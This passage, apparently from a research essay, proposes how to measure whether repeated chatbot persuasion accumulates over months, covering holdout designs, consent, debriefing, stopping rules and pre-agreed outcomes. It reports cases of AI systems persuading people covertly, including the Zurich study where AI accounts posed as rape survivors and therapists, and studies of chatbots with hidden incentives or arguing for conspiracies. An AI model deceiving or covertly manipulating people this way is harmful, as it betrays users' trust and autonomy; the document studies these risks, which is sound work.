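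If users influence each other, comparing those with and without a chatbot feature would underestimate its effect. Brynjolfsson and colleagues note that their experiment shows what happens when one person stops seeing advertisements and everyone else continues. Similarly, people denied the chatbot feature would still talk to colleagues who have it and might pick up opinions from them. Delaying the feature in randomly chosen towns would reduce this problem but require a much larger experiment.

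Companies seldom run tests this long. *Estimating Effects of Long-Term Treatments* attributes this to drawbacks such as tying up users and delaying product changes, and notes that people may respond more strongly to a feature while it is new. Discarding the first weeks of data removes some of this novelty effect, but Li points out that it also gives more weight to later conversations, when the groups may be asking about quite different things.

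*Experiment design and modeling for long-term studies in ads* (Hohnhold, O'Brien and Tang, 2015) summarises how Google measures whether users become more or less likely to ignore advertisements. Researchers show two groups different advertisements for a long period and then show both groups the same ones, so any difference that remains must be in the users rather than the product. *Focus on the Long-Term*, the paper being summarised, reports that the quality of earlier advertisements drives the change in users. An AI company could do the same by giving its holdout and its ordinary users an identical conversation at the end and checking which group the conversation persuades more.

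Outside researchers can sometimes learn from changes they didn't arrange. *Robustness of Chatbot LLM Judgments of Presidential Actions and Hypothetical Reforms* (2026) reports one from September 2026, when Mistral, a French AI company, moved the researchers' account to a new version of its chatbot. The researchers had been asking the same questions every day, and the chatbot's comments on presidential actions suddenly became almost three times as long and its judgements more cautious, although the main visible sign of the change was a renamed option. Mistral moved accounts in phases, so if the order had nothing to do with users' opinions, researchers could compare people moved early with people moved late.

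Usually, though, the people using the old and new versions of a chatbot differ in some other way too. A change in September 2026 fell during a US election campaign, so a comparison of opinions before and after it would mix the effects of the two. When users choose the new version themselves, they may differ from those who stay with the old one. *Priming, Path-dependence, and Plasticity* (2026) examines 246 GPT-3.5 users who chose to try GPT-4 and who may well be more curious than most. *The Day My Chatbot Changed* (2026) compares public reviews of different versions of Character AI, a social chatbot, without following individuals. More complaints after an update could mean that users changed their minds, or that different users wrote the reviews. A natural experiment about persuasion would need repeated surveys of the same people, begun before anyone knew the change was coming.

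### Consent and stopping rules

The Zurich researchers ran GPT-4o on r/ChangeMyView without users' consent. Sen, Hébert-Dufresne and colleagues (2025) report in *Ethical Frameworks for Conducting Social Challenge Studies* that the researchers' accounts posted about 1,700 comments in 404 threads over a month, and that some accounts posed as rape survivors or therapists. *How Far Did They Go?* (2026) lists further objections from the community, including that the researchers broke its rules against undisclosed automation and used personal information without permission to tailor arguments.

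Sen and colleagues compare such research with medical trials that deliberately infect healthy volunteers. US rules allow a waiver of informed consent only if the risk is minimal, the waiver doesn't harm participants' rights or welfare, the research couldn't practicably be done without the waiver, and participants receive relevant information afterwards where appropriate. The fuel-tax trial would fail the third condition, because most of it doesn't need deception. Researchers can still measure whether the effects add up if the assistant argues openly. The AI in the election experiments persuaded participants even though they knew it would try to.

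Only a test of hidden remarks requires concealment, and even then people can consent to it in general terms, as they did in the stealth experiment. The consent form in *The Hidden Puppet Master* (2026) tells participants that the researchers are withholding some details to keep the results valid, and they learn about the AI's hidden incentives at the end. Everyone, including the control group, should get the same warning, so that any extra watchfulness it causes can't explain differences between groups.

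Debriefing conflicts with long follow-ups. Revealing the hidden arguments straight away may undo the effect whose duration researchers want to measure, but waiting a year leaves people under undisclosed influence for that long. It is probably least bad to debrief people about hidden arguments after the one-month survey and use only the openly persuaded groups to study longer-term effects. The debriefing should include corrections where needed, as it did in *Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies* (2026) after a chatbot had argued for a conspiracy theory. Participants in *Tailored to you* could also have their data deleted once they knew which version of the chatbot they had used.

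The topic should be one people can easily change their minds about again, with no vote, large purchase or medical decision due before the debriefing. Arguing for the tax with half the participants and against it with the rest would keep the trial from pushing public opinion one way. The researchers should also check the assistant's facts, since participants can't be relied on to spot errors. Hackenburg and colleagues found almost no correlation (0.05) between the share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate and people's sense that the persuader had made things up.

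Even surveys can do some harm. Sen and colleagues cite an experiment by Clifford and Sullivan in which answering questions about conspiracy theories raised belief in them by 3%. The rise mostly disappeared when the questions offered an alternative explanation.

A small pilot can catch unexpected problems. In a two-day pilot with 119 people before the main study in *Tailored to you*, the model sometimes heightened the emotion in a conversation, so the researchers changed its instructions. During the trial, the assistant should stop arguing with anyone who shows distress, and an independent board should be able to end a group's exposure. The board might act if average opinion moved by more than 0.8 SD, or if people began seeing much less of their friends. Simple addition predicts 0.65 SD immediately after the sixth conversation, so the 0.8 SD limit would apply only if influence grew faster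 than that. The researchers must set these limits beforehand, because stopping whenever an effect looks large tends to exaggerate it.

Complete logs are also a risk. Hackenburg and colleagues withhold most of their transcripts because they often contain personal data, and because transcripts labeled with how much each person's views changed could be used to train more persuasive models. They instead share measurements computed from the conversations, which is a sensible compromise for a longer trial too.

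### Results to agree on beforehand

Before anyone sees the data, the two sides should agree on what results would change their minds. The monthly group's lead over the month-6 group should be about 0.13 SD if effects add and zero if they don't, so a fair dividing line is 0.065 SD. With 1,300 people in each group, the confidence interval would extend about 0.035 SD on either side of the estimate. If the whole interval lay above the line, proponents of the minimal-effects reading should accept that repeated persuasion accumulates. If the whole interval lay below it, and researchers had confirmed from the logs that people heard the arguments, proponents of the cumulative-influence reading should give up the claim that repeated arguments add up over six months on an issue like this.

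The minimal-effects reading would remain plausible despite the first result if people avoided the conversations when they were free to. If the optional group's views moved by clearly more than 0.05 SD, proponents of that reading should also stop relying on avoidance as a defense. If they moved by clearly less, proponents of the cumulative-influence reading should accept that people seldom seek out enough argument to change their views, although a provider could still raise the subject without being asked.

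If trust builds up, the effect should be larger in month 6 than in month 1, and a trial that rules out a difference of more than 0.05 SD would be reason to drop the idea. Researchers who expect habits to change should name the habit and test it with a company holdout. For example, if people with a warm chatbot that remembers them consulted their friends as often after two years as people without one, this would count against an effect of warmth and memory on that habit, whether or not their opinions on tax had changed.

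Some results would support part of each reading. If the effects of monthly conversations added up only among people who didn't receive the rival newsletter, the danger would be greatest for users who hear little from anyone else.
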